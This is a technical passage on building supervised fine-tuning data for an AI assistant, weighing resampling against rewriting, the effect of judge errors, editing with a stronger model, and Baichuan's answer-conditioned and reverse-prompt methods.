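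Resampling, or asking the assistant for another response, is often cheaper than rewriting. If each new response has a probability p of being acceptable, the developer needs 1/p of them on average. If rewriting and checking a response costs ten times as much as generating and judging one, resampling is cheaper when p is above 10%. On the hard prompts in the earlier example, where 30% of responses were acceptable, the assistant would need 3.3 attempts on average. If only 1% were acceptable, it would need 100, and rewriting would be cheaper.

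Errors in judging make resampling even less attractive on the hardest prompts. Suppose a judge accepts every good response and 5% of bad ones. About 90% of the responses it accepts are good when p is 30%, but only 17% are good when p is 1%. An automatic check, such as a program that calculates the journey time, removes this problem and most of the cost.

Editing can also get more out of the same amount of computation. Nvidia's researchers took the best of 16 responses from their 70B model and scored 88.5 on Arena Hard. When they instead generated 8 responses and edited each one with plenty of feedback, at a similar cost, the best edited response scored 91.0. People saw a smaller advantage for the edited system over the model's ordinary answers. On 44 prompts, they preferred it 16 times and the ordinary answer 7 times, with no clear difference on the other 21. If the two were equally good,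 a split at least that uneven would occur about 9% of the time. (The test began with 50 prompts, but the researchers left out six because an annotator had marked both responses invalid.)

A stronger model can write a fresh answer in seconds, but the CLAIR results suggest having it revise the assistant's answer instead, so that the two answers differ in fewer irrelevant ways. Not every company can use a stronger model. Nvidia used only models whose licenses allow commercial use and kept ChatGPT's responses out of its data, and a company that already has the strongest model has no stronger one to use.

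If only an expert can solve the problem, the expert can supply just the answer and have a model write the rest. For mathematics, Baichuan gave a language model the reference answer and had it write out the steps, which improved the solutions considerably. Some reference answers were wrong, so Baichuan told the model to treat each one as 95% likely to be correct. For the train question, an expert would supply "2 h 35 min" and the assistant would write the explanation in its own words, which should also keep the perplexity low. Someone still has to check the steps, since a model given the answer can make up steps that lead to it.

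For creative tasks, Baichuan also started from good writing. It collected essays and popular posts and had a model write a prompt that each one would answer. This produces excellent SFT examples without asking annotators to write them, but the examples don't answer the prompt on which the assistant failed. If the assistant has written two bad wedding speeches, training it on a prize-winning essay about autumn will not teach it what was wrong with the speeches.
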